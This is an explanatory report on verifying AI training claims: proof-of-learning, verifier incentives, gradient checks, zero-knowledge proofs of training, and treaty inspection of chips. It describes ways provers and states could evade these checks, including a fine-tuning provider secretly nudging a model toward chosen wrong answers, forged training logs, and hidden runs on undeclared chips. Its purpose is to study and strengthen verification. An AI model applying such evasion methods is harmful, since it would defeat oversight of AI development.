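Zhao and colleagues tested their scheme on small image classifiers with 1,000 stages. Five of the six cheats never succeeded, because every stage in those transcripts was false and so a single check was enough to detect the cheat. In the sixth, the prover trained only some stages honestly, and the cheat's success depended on the number of checks, as the theory predicts.

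Zhao and colleagues also raise a problem that earlier schemes ignored, known as the verifier's dilemma. If the checks deter all cheating, verifiers never find any. Checking costs money, so a profit-seeking verifier reports a pass without looking, and the deterrent disappears. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule can give everyone an incentive to follow a fixed honest strategy.

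The solution resembles adding pictures of weapons to airport X-ray images to keep screeners alert. The prover trains a secret random selection of stages with one of two alternative seeds. These stages are valid, but only a verifier who repeats them can tell which seed the prover used. Verifiers earn a bonus for each of these stages they identify and pay a penalty for wrong answers. Five verifiers vote on each stage, and the majority decides.

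A cheating prover can sometimes pass off a false stage as one of these special stages, so each check catches a false stage only half the time. If one verifier colludes with the prover, the chance of catching a false stage falls to 5 in 16, and the system needs 60% more checks to compensate. If two collude, the chance falls to 1 in 8, and the system needs 300% more checks.

### Deposits and gradient checks

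Two people who worked on that system also worked on the scheme by Su and colleagues, which keeps the financial incentives and deals seriously with hardware noise. It covers outsourced fine-tuning, in which a company hires a provider to adapt an existing model. The company publishes the starting model, the data and its order, and the training settings beforehand, so the provider chooses none of these.

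The verifier repeats a training interval from the provider's committed checkpoint, then uses the same batch to compute one gradient at its own final weights and another at the provider's. Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights because training software often clips or shrinks updates, which can hide a deviation in the weights. The verifier sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and compares the whole profile, from smallest to largest, with the profile from honest replays on different chips. It uses the whole profile because a large change to a few weights might barely affect a single distance. In deployment, the verifier allows differences up to three times the honest profile.

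Su and colleagues first tried four ways of cutting corners, such as using less data than declared or computing in lower precision. The scheme caught all four, with differences typically between 700 and 2 million times the limit. They then tested a provider who nudges the model towards chosen wrong answers. Without any check, this worked on 86% of the targets for Qwen3-4B and on all the targets for an image classifier and a text classifier. Similar manipulation barely affected the overall accuracy of Qwen3-4B and the image classifier, so a customer who only tested the finished model would have missed it.

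The same provider had to stay within a fixed limit on the distance between weights, as in the 2021 scheme, while the number of steps between checkpoints varied. The table shows the share of chosen answers that the provider managed to change within that limit.

| Steps between checkpoints | Text classifier (BERT-large) | Language model (Qwen3-4B) | Image classifier (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|
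| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

With the gradient check, the share was zero in every case. The comparison puts re-execution at a slight disadvantage because it uses a fixed limit instead of the scaled tolerance that Fang and colleagues proposed. Still, it shows how much the common practice of saving fewer checkpoints can weaken a distance check.

The manipulation test covered 100 training steps. Over those steps, the typical nudge that the gradient check allowed moved Qwen3-4B about 1/70,000 of the way to a wrong answer. If nudges added up in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would move it about a seventh of the way, but Su and colleagues did not test whether nudges add up this way.

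Checking takes fairly little computation because the committee of five verifiers repeats only a random sample of the training. In a run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, the committee samples 25 of the 500 intervals (5%), and checking adds 14.3% to the computation. The committee would catch a provider that cheated in 50 of the 500 intervals about 93% of the time, but one that cheated in a single interval only 5% of the time.

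Su and colleagues rely on a deposit to cover the cases that sampling misses. The provider loses the deposit L if it fails an audit, and cheating doesn't pay if

L > [(C_train − C_dev) + (1 − p) × V] / (p − f) − R

Here C_train − C_dev is the computing cost saved by cheating, p is the probability of detection, f is the rate of false rejections, R is the payment for the job, and V is any private benefit from cheating successfully. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 is enough for their example. This is $24 (roughly the cost of renting the graphics card for the run) divided by the 5% audit rate, plus the committee's fee. They therefore seem to assume that the only gain from cheating is the saved computing.

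The required deposit rises sharply with V, the private benefit of cheating. With a 5% chance of detection and the 0.5% rate of false rejections that Su and colleagues use, a cheat who saves nothing on computing needs a deposit of about 21 times V, less the payment. A provider who could sell a backdoor for $1 million would have to deposit about $21 million. A government that valued a secret military advantage at $10 billion would have to deposit about $210 billion, and somebody would have to be able to collect it. The formula works well for a company that cuts corners on a small job, but it offers little protection against anyone who values the cheating far more than the training.

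Su and colleagues assume that participants act for profit and that most of the committee is honest, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored totals. Their scheme offers no privacy during an audit, and they warn that a limit calibrated for one kind of training may not suit another.

### What "resists all known attacks" is worth

The 2021 scheme also withstood every attack that its designers tried. The value of such a result depends mostly on whether the attacks were designed to defeat the scheme being tested. Choi and colleagues tested their memorisation checks partly on forgeries that other researchers had built to fool distance checks. Those researchers had no reason to imitate memorisation, because no one was checking for it then. Chang and colleagues likewise tested their method mainly on forgeries that predate it.

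Su and colleagues set a harder test, because their attacker knows the rule and pushes as far as it allows. They tried 100 chosen targets for each model and none succeeded, so the true success rate of this attack under these conditions is probably below 3%. But they tested only one kind of attack, against a defence they had designed themselves. They also did not test the methods of Chang and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues.

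Some parts of these schemes don't rely on anticipating particular attacks. A forger who wants to change the dataset without changing Choi and colleagues' seed has to defeat a hash function. Random checks after a commitment also work against any attack whose false steps fail when repeated. The memorisation test and the calibrated gradient limit, however, rest on how networks and chips behaved in experiments, and a forger may find a case where they behave differently.

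## Cryptographic proofs of training: what they prove and what they cost

Forgers beat proof-of-learning without breaking any cryptography. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, class proof-of-learning as a low-overhead method that gives statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. The forgeries are therefore not evidence against zero-knowledge proofs of training, which don't rely on an error tolerance or on sampling by the verifier. The drawback of those proofs is the amount of computation the prover must do.

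### From a training step to a list of equations

A proof system works on equations between whole numbers, so the prover first rewrites the training step as a list of them. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w × x, and let the loss be half the squared error. One step of gradient descent is then four equations:

p = w × x

e = p − y

g = e × x

w′ = w − η × g

With w = 3, x = 2, y = 5 and η = 1, the prediction p is 6, the error e is 1, the gradient g is 2 and the new weight w′ is 1. Anyone who claims that w′ is 2 has to supply values of p, e and g that violate at least one equation. Cryptographers call the equations constraints, and they call the values the prover keeps secret, here the weights, the data and the intermediate values, the witness.

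The arithmetic uses a finite field, which in the simplest case means whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at 12. Field elements have no decimals, so most systems multiply every value by a fixed scale and round the result. At a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.1254 becomes 125.

Matrix multiplications, which make up most of a training step, are sums of products and translate easily, but operations such as the exponentials in a language model or the rule that replaces negative values with zero don't. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Xia and colleagues call this a lookup argument.

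The sumcheck protocol saves the verifier from having to check billions of equations one at a time. Suppose the prover has committed to its data and claims that about a million (2^20) products add up to v. In each round the prover sends a short polynomial that summarises the remaining sum, and the verifier replies with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms, so after 20 rounds a single value remains, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

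A prover who starts from a false v has to send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the verifier's random number reveals the false claim unless it is one of those two points. In a field with about 2^256 elements, the chance of escaping detection over the 20 rounds is at most 40 in 2^256.

The chance that a false statement passes does not depend on the size of its error. In the 2021 scheme, a false step could pass if its error stayed below δ. With a cryptographic proof, changing one digit of one weight makes the statement false, and the verifier almost certainly rejects it.

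Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, estimate that their system has about a 1 in 2^127 chance of accepting a false statement (its soundness error). Nearly all of that is the assumed chance that someone breaks the commitment, since the chance that a false statement passes because of lucky random numbers is below 1 in 2^209.

Many systems also offer knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who convinces the verifier must have the secret values. Without it, the verifier would learn only that training on some dataset leads from these starting weights to these final weights, which might be true even if the prover never had such a dataset.

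### Folding many steps into one proof

A run of 78,000 steps produces 78,000 statements of the same form. Folding merges two of them into one by adding a random multiple of the second to the first. If either was false, the merged statement is false too, except with negligible probability. Repeated folding leaves a single statement, and the prover proves only that one.

*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) applies a folding method called Nova to a small network that processes a sequence by repeating the same operation, with 118,062 constraints per repetition. The proof is 1.4 kB and takes 7.9 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of repetitions. The prover needs 8.6 seconds to set up and then about 0.8 seconds per repetition, so 64 repetitions take 59 seconds and 256 take about 210. The network was answering queries rather than training, but in training, too, folding keeps the verifier's work constant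 while the prover's work grows with the length of the run.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines proofs of training steps in a tree, where each proof confirms that the ones below it are valid. The prover doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps the run had.

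### What it costs to prove every step

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical proofs of training, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Later systems cover neural networks. ZKAudit and Kaizen prove training steps of image classifiers. VeriLoRA covers low-rank fine-tuning, a kind of training that needs less computation, in which the developer leaves a large language model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The table uses figures collected by Liang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues. The hardware and settings differ, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

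| System | What the proof covers | Weights | Proving time | Size of proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression | about 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation | 350 MB | 30 s |
| ZKAudit | One step, image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | One step, image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
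| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, language model | 3 to 13 billion, nearly all fixed | 122–249 s | – | 14–31% of proving time |

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that another system, zkDL, proves training steps for image networks with tens of millions of weights.

Kaizen has the largest model among the systems in the table that update all of a network's weights. It takes 882 seconds to prove each step, so proving the 78,000 steps that Jia and colleagues used for their small classifier would take about 2.2 years, and proving a million steps would take about 28 years. A prover with many machines could prove different steps at once, because the tree combines the proofs afterwards, but the total computation would stay the same.

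A frontier language model with 405 billion weights is about 40,000 times the size of Kaizen's network. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step would take more than a year, and proving a run of 100,000 steps would take about 112,000 machine-years. The much larger batches in frontier training would add to this. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

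Cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning are feasible. At VeriLoRA's slowest reported speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on a single graphics chip. The proof still takes roughly 1,000 times as long as the step it covers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step, but it doesn't give the size of the model, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

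Xia and colleagues trace the slowness to several causes:

- AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but many proof systems compute with numbers of about 256 bits.
- The witness includes every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 TB of chip memory in total, and it fits on one chip only because the prover handles the layers one after another.
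- The prover has to commit to all of this data and then move much of it in and out of memory.

Rounding is also a problem. Training chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, while these systems prove a version of the computation that uses scaled whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof concerns a different computation from the one the chips performed. A developer could train in the proof-friendly arithmetic from the start, and Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations make a language model only 2–3% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. But the proof then can't cover a run that a developer has already completed in floating point.

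### Proofs about the finished model only

Some researchers avoid the computation needed to prove every training step by proving a property of the finished model instead. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that the model lies within a certain distance of the best possible one, so the size of the statement doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The method needs a loss with a single lowest point, as in logistic regression, so it doesn't work for deep networks.

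For language models, Liang and colleagues prove only the loss that the model achieves. The prover and verifier first agree on the model's design and how to measure the loss. The prover then commits to the weights before the verifier chooses the test text, so the prover can't tune the model to the test. Finally, the prover runs the model once on the text and proves that the reported loss is correct.

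Liang and colleagues report proofs of 17 to 20 MiB for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. These proofs take 41 to 59 seconds to make and less than half a second to check. For 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the prover does that only once per model. The researchers calculated these times by adding separate timings for the main operations, measured on made-up inputs and partly interpolated, and did not time a complete proof.

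zkLLMPoT, a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, doesn't show how anyone trained the model. A thief who commits to stolen weights can make the same proof as the owner. So can a developer who used a hundred times more computation than declared or trained on forbidden data. Liang and colleagues themselves say that a certificate should not be read as a guarantee about a model's origin.

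Proofs about the finished model are still useful for checking claims about what it can do. A verifier could test whether a model that a company advertises for medical work predicts medical text better than an earlier version. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which specialised training lowered the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference that the proof could easily detect. The verifier could also supply a passage from a forbidden dataset and look for an unusually low loss, which suggests that the model has memorised it. A normal loss would not show that the developer avoided the dataset, since models don't memorise most of what they train on.

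### A proposal for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to prove facts about the largest training runs. They require it to add less than 10% to the cost of training, because they think no developer would accept much more on a run of this size. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, with an assumed training budget of $100 million.

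They get the cost down by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run:

1. Before training, the prover publishes one hash that covers the description of a training step, the dataset and the starting weights. The verifier publishes a commitment to a secret random number.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, and devices attached to the network cables hash the traffic between machines. The hashes form a chain.
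3. After the verifier has signed the end of the chain, it reveals its random number, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
4. The prover reloads the stored weights and repeats those steps on its own chips. It then proves that the chosen entries match the published hashes and follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

The proof comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and proves that it ran them correctly. Here it runs a public checking program while keeping the description of the model secret. The weights and data never leave the prover, which is a big improvement on ordinary re-execution. The verifier also doesn't need to tolerate small numerical differences, because the prover has to train in a way that gives identical results every time.

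The verifier checks 4,605 random entries in each matrix multiplication. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. If only 0.01% are false, the verifier misses them 63% of the time. The proof is feasible only because of this sampling. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full training step takes 2.6 × 10^13 constraints with sampling and 5.5 × 10^18 without. At the speed they assume, 1,024 chips would need about 7 hours to prove a step with sampling and about 170 years without it.

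The verifier can ask for smaller proofs as well. The paper suggests this mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the verifier checks | Proving time on 1,024 chips | Cost of each proof | Number of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

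The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2% in the paper's own measurements. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%, bringing the paper's estimated total to roughly 2–10%.

This estimate is optimistic. Exact repetition slowed training by 8.2% when the model processed 8,192 tokens at once, and the slowdown about doubled each time they doubled that length. Longer texts would probably push the total into double digits. The measurements also cover only one way of dividing the work between chips. Another common way splits single matrix multiplications between the chips of one machine, and there the best repeatable method they found lost 64% of the communication speed. They expect that a custom program could avoid this loss, but nobody has written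 one.

The cost estimate for a "full step" also assumes only 2,048 tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a run of this size needs about 15 trillion tokens, or 150 million in each of 100,000 steps. So a $14,000 proof seems to cover only a tiny part of a step. The verifier can pick that part at random, but proving the whole step would take far more computation.

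Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their design's security "detection-grade". If 1% of all steps are false, a verifier that samples 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of missing every false one. But they estimate that 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $7–14 million, many times the 0.33% in their budget. The ten full-step proofs in the budget would miss the same forgery 90% of the time. The 10,000 cheap checks would catch it if the false steps were false throughout, but probably not if each contained only a few false operations. If only one step in 100,000 is false, 1,000 samples would find it 1% of the time.

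Each proof is cryptographic, but the conclusion about the whole run is statistical, as it is when a verifier re-runs random steps after a commitment.

The design does better on the narrower question of whether a developer used more computation than it declared. If the model's layers are larger than declared, its starting weights won't match the published hash. Extra training steps show up in the network traffic. If the developer secretly used twice as much data as declared, half the steps contain data that isn't in the committed dataset, so seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. For 10% more data, the verifier needs 49 checks for the same chance.

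Faulty chips also complicate verification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size suffers between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors, in which a chip returns a wrong value without reporting a fault. When an honest prover repeats such a step, the results no longer match the hashes. If the verifier tolerates these mismatches, a dishonest prover can disguise false steps as hardware errors, but if it doesn't, it will sometimes accuse honest provers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing hardware errors from cheating as an open problem.

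The researchers had specified this system but not built it when they published the proposal. They measured the slowdown from exact repetition and part of the overhead from hashing. The proving times are based on an assumed speed of a million constraints per second per chip, which the researchers say may be optimistic. Nobody had yet produced a proof for the backward pass of a full language model, the part of training that computes the gradients, in the number formats that chips use. The researchers call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle to it would force a redesign.

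They nevertheless expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. It would cover only pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models are increasingly important at the frontier.

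### When the proof system has a bug

Software that implements a sound protocol can still accept false statements. A common mistake is to leave out a constraint. If a programmer forgot the equation e = p − y in the one-weight example, the prover could choose any error, and therefore any new weight, and still produce a valid proof of the other three equations.

RISC Zero, whose virtual machine Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their reference, disclosed a mistake of this type in 2025. A missing constraint on some processor instructions would have let a dishonest prover prove wrong results. The company fixed it in a new version. A treaty inspectorate would need a way to install such fixes quickly and would have to decide what to do about proofs it had already accepted.

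In interactive protocols such as sumcheck, the verifier sends the prover random numbers, which is inconvenient if many people want to check the same proof. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction by replacing each random number with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. Some implementations left part of the statement being proved out of the hash, so a prover could adjust that part after learning the "random" number. Including the whole statement in the hash prevents this.

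A more basic problem is that security arguments for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash function's outputs as truly random. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that these arguments can fail for proofs based on GKR, a protocol that chains sumchecks through the layers of a computation. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a program for which a false result passes. They could also turn an ordinary program into one that computes the same function but lets a false result through, so testing the program's outputs would not reveal the problem.

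Xia and colleagues place most provers for large AI models in the same family of proof systems, so the result matters for training proofs. But the programs in question are contrived, and a verifier can defend itself by writing or inspecting the program and by choosing a hash function too complex for the program to compute. An inspectorate that deals with one prover at a time can also avoid Fiat–Shamir by sending its own random numbers.

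### From the proved statement to the claim

If a system has no bugs and covers every step, it proves that the committed final weights are what the declared training program produces from the committed starting weights and data. This is slightly different from what verifiers usually want to know.

A proof of training doesn't show that the training data are harmless. A developer who commits to a collection of software exploits and trains on it as declared will get a valid proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about oracles, programs that fetch outside data for a verified computation. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

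Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest having the prover run a public classifier on random samples of the committed data and prove what share it flags. If it flags none of 4,600 sampled documents, the verifier can be 99% confident that it would flag fewer than 0.1% of all documents. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is about 15 billion tokens, more than Choi and colleagues used to train GPT-2. The method can therefore limit the amount of forbidden data but can't rule it out. Because the classifier is public, the prover can also rewrite forbidden data until it passes.

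The starting weights leave a bigger gap for anyone trying to limit computation. The June 2026 design commits the prover to its starting weights but doesn't yet prove where they came from. A developer could do most of the training beforehand, commit to the result as its starting point, and then give valid proofs for the rest. Deriving the starting weights from a public seed, as Choi and colleagues do, would close this gap for runs that start from scratch, but other runs would still need a chain of trust.

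The proof also applies only to the weights that the prover committed to. To link it to a model in use, the verifier needs further evidence that the prover is running those weights. zkLLMPoT has the same limitation, since a prover could commit to a harmless model and deploy a different one. A proof of a declared run gives no information about undeclared runs.

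## How a state under a treaty differs from a model thief

A model thief has finished weights and needs a training history to go with them. A state that breaks an AI treaty already has the true history, but it needs inspectors to believe a different one or never learn that the run happened. The table compares the thief in the 2021 threat model with the state that Shavit and later writers on treaties have in mind.

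| | Model thief | State under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To pass as the trainer of a stolen model for less than the cost of training it | To understate a run, misdescribe its data or method, or hide it |
| Resources | Less than the cost of training, or the theft would be pointless | Enough to pay for the training and for an expensive deception as well |
| Access to the original run | Final weights and perhaps the data, but not the checkpoints or the random choices | Everything, including the true transcript |
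| Control of the hardware | Only its own machines | Owns the chips that did the run, and may be colluding with the company that designed them |
| Number of claimants | At least two, the thief and the owner | One |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks. They want verification to make violations several orders of magnitude more costly, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. The 2021 scheme only had to make cheating take as much computation as honest training, and that requirement would hardly deter such a state.

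Inspectors have some advantages over a court. Shavit treats the state as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that cheats only if it can still appear compliant. Such a state can't refuse to hand over a log, because inspectors, like auditors, would take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Inspectors can also set the rules before training starts, whereas a court has to work with whatever log the owner kept.

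### Which failures carry over

A state can exploit a verifier's loose tolerance or predictable choice of segments just as a thief can. But a treaty could require provers to commit to their logs during training, derive their starting weights from a public seed, and use arithmetic that gives identical results when repeated.

Thudi and colleagues described a way to swap the data in a logged training run. It requires the complete log, which a state has for its own runs but a model thief lacks.

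The forgeries by Zhang and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, which take little computation, also matter under a treaty. A thief wants credit for somebody else's computation, but a state might want an innocent explanation for what its chips were doing while they trained a forbidden model. A forged log of a permitted run would provide one, but only if it took little computation to make, since otherwise the chips would have no time left for the forbidden run.

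Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors can account for all of a state's chips, the state has no spare computation for forgery, and the problem becomes more like the one that Jia and colleagues tried to solve. This argument is partly circular. Inspectors account for the chips by adding up the declared work, so they need to know that the declarations are true, but their confidence in the declarations depends partly on having accounted for the chips.

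The assumption that has held up best is that nobody can construct a genuine training history for finished weights with little computation. It protects inspectors less than owners, because the experiments supporting it were about forging with less computation than training takes, and a state could use more.

Verifying a state's training claims raises some new problems. Jia and colleagues required the training algorithm to come from an accepted list, but a state's developers will use their own secret code. Baker and colleagues warn that a program submitted as training code might do something else when the verifier runs it. They suggest requiring the code to follow the structure of gradient descent, with separate functions for the loss, the gradient and the weight update, so that the verifier can recompute the gradient with its own software.

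Inspectors may not be able to trust the prover's chips, and the prover won't let them take away a copy of its weights. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The prover loads its transcript there, and only the result of the check leaves the cluster.

### Ten thousand chips left out of a declaration

Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is Shavit's figure for Nvidia's H100. It declares 90,000 of them and a single training run. Even if the inspectors repeat every step of that run and get identical weights, or receive a cryptographic proof that covers every operation, they learn nothing from this about the other 10,000 chips.

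At full speed, 10,000 such chips take 11.6 days to do 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At half speed, which Baker and colleagues describe as already common in training, they take 23 days and would do almost 4 × 10^25 operations in three months.

The state could hide a training run without a secret building, by leaving the chips in the declared data centre and saying that they were idle or running weather simulations. The inspectors would then have to estimate how much computing the whole site was doing. If their estimate could be off by 10%, the hidden run would fit within that error.

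### Shavit's framework

Shavit's 2023 proposal is meant to find chips like these. He modelled it on the inspections that support the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which deal with a similar difficulty, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. It works as follows:

1. Governments track every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards and keep a directory of who owns it. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the necessary precision.
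2. Software built into each chip interrupts it at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory to the prover's storage. It also records a hash of them that the prover can't alter. The moments have to be random, because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. For each one they check the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. A state that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres can send the chips to a neutral site.
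4. For each hash, the prover has to supply a training transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors check the transcript and then check whether the run it describes broke any rules.

The physical inspections matter because a state with unlimited access to its own chips can probably defeat their security features. But this usually damages the chip, and Shavit expects inspectors to notice the damage.

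The number of inspections follows from the same formula as random checks of training steps. If a share q of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and each had a probability m of recording a snapshot in the period under inspection, then s random inspections find at least one such chip with probability

1 − (1 − q × m)^s

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, which gives m = 95% over a month. In the example, q is 10%, so 24 inspections have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 chips if the directory lists all 100,000. If it lists only the 90,000 declared chips, no number of inspections will find the others.

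Catching smaller runs takes many more inspections. Shavit calculated that detecting a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 inspections a year if there were 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock of chips. Shavit's figure of 10 million was more than five times the world total in 2022, but Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

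The guarantee has several gaps. A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run passed the legal limit, so Shavit promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Scientists also use AI chips for other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell a chip doing that from one training a neural network. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

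### The transcript problem Shavit left open

Inspectors can learn almost nothing from a snapshot alone. A large model's weights are split across many chips, so an inspector who finds a fragment on one chip doesn't know what the other fragments contain or how many there are. Only a transcript can connect the fragment to a training run, so the framework depends on inspectors being able to recognise false transcripts.

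Shavit calls this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A prover has a true transcript 𝕋 of the training that produced weights W, and the verifier must accept it with high probability. A spoof is a transcript that differs substantially from 𝕋 in its data or settings. A protocol is J-efficient if verification takes at most J time. It is F-hard if no method running in less than F time can turn 𝕋 into a spoof that the verifier accepts with probability greater than 1 − δ₂.

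He leaves δ₂ open, and a treaty's drafters would have to choose it carefully. If δ₂ were 0.1, a protocol could count as F-hard even if a quick forgery succeeded 89% of the time. An inspectorate would want δ₂ close to 1, so that even a 5% chance of success counted as a break. It would also want F to be far more than what the training run itself requires.

Shavit considers the problem strictly harder than proof-of-learning, because the forger knows the true transcript and has more computation. He and two colleagues proposed the first partial solution, proof-of-training-data, later the same year.

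Under Shavit's framework, inspectors hold hashes of weights that the chips recorded at moments the prover didn't choose, whereas the claimant in an ownership dispute chooses every checkpoint in the log except the last. A forged log of a permitted run is therefore useless unless it also leads to those weights. Shavit suggests strengthening this by having the chips record a hash of the planned data and settings when training starts. A cheating prover would then have to commit to a false plan before knowing what weights the real run would produce. Shavit doesn't see how to extend this to reinforcement learning, and the seed that Choi and colleagues later proposed doesn't cover it either.

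He also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that a prover can't prepare for them. But outside researchers found the weaknesses in proof-of-learning by reading the published schemes, and nobody outside the inspectorate could check a secret test that way. Baker and colleagues recommend publishing some methods for scrutiny and keeping others confidential.

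### Where transcripts fit into the RAND plan

Baker and colleagues' 2025 working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself if fully built, so states can combine them in case one fails. Only one layer requires re-running parts of a declared training run.

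| Layer | What inspectors rely on | Role of re-running | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Certificates in which the chips attest to the work they did | Not essential | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Recorded traffic between chips | Re-running small pieces of code; weaker taps mainly support fuller re-running | Nobody can yet confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
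| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Essential | Tests for forged declarations are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | None | Staff may be loyal or know too little |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | None | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | None | Effectiveness is hard to predict |

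In the analog-sensor layer, inspectors re-run samples of the declared work to confirm that it happened, then use the sensors to check that it explains what all the chips were doing. One of the paper's methods assumes that the prover ran its chips efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the 100,000 chips in the earlier example are all at one site and run for 30 days, for a total of 72 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, the declared work would use all of them. But if the state's engineers have secretly reached 60%, the declared work took only 60 million chip-hours. The other 12 million are equivalent to nearly 17,000 chips working undetected for the whole month.

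Inspectors can close this gap by assuming high utilisation, but then an honest state with less skilled engineers can't explain all its chip-hours and looks guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such states technical help and comparing the chips' power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. They consider the off-chip methods (sensors and network taps) most useful when it doesn't matter much if a fairly small share of the computing goes undeclared.

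### What would still work without transcripts

If inspectors couldn't detect forged transcripts, Shavit's framework would lose most of its value. They would still know who owned the chips in the directory and whether anyone had tampered with them, but they couldn't interpret the snapshots. Analog sensors would have a similar weakness, because inspectors could still estimate how heavily the chips were used, but a forged log could account for that use.

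The layer that relies on security features in the chips would still work in principle. A secure chip can certify which code and data it processed, so nobody has to repeat the work to find out. But this requires trusting the chip, and Baker and colleagues expect current designs to have flaws that a determined state could exploit, including some that manufacturers can't fix in chips they have already sold. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

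The three layers that rely on people don't use re-running, but an inspector can still show a declaration to an engineer and ask whether it is true. Large projects involve many engineers. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But a state could confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people involved to fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

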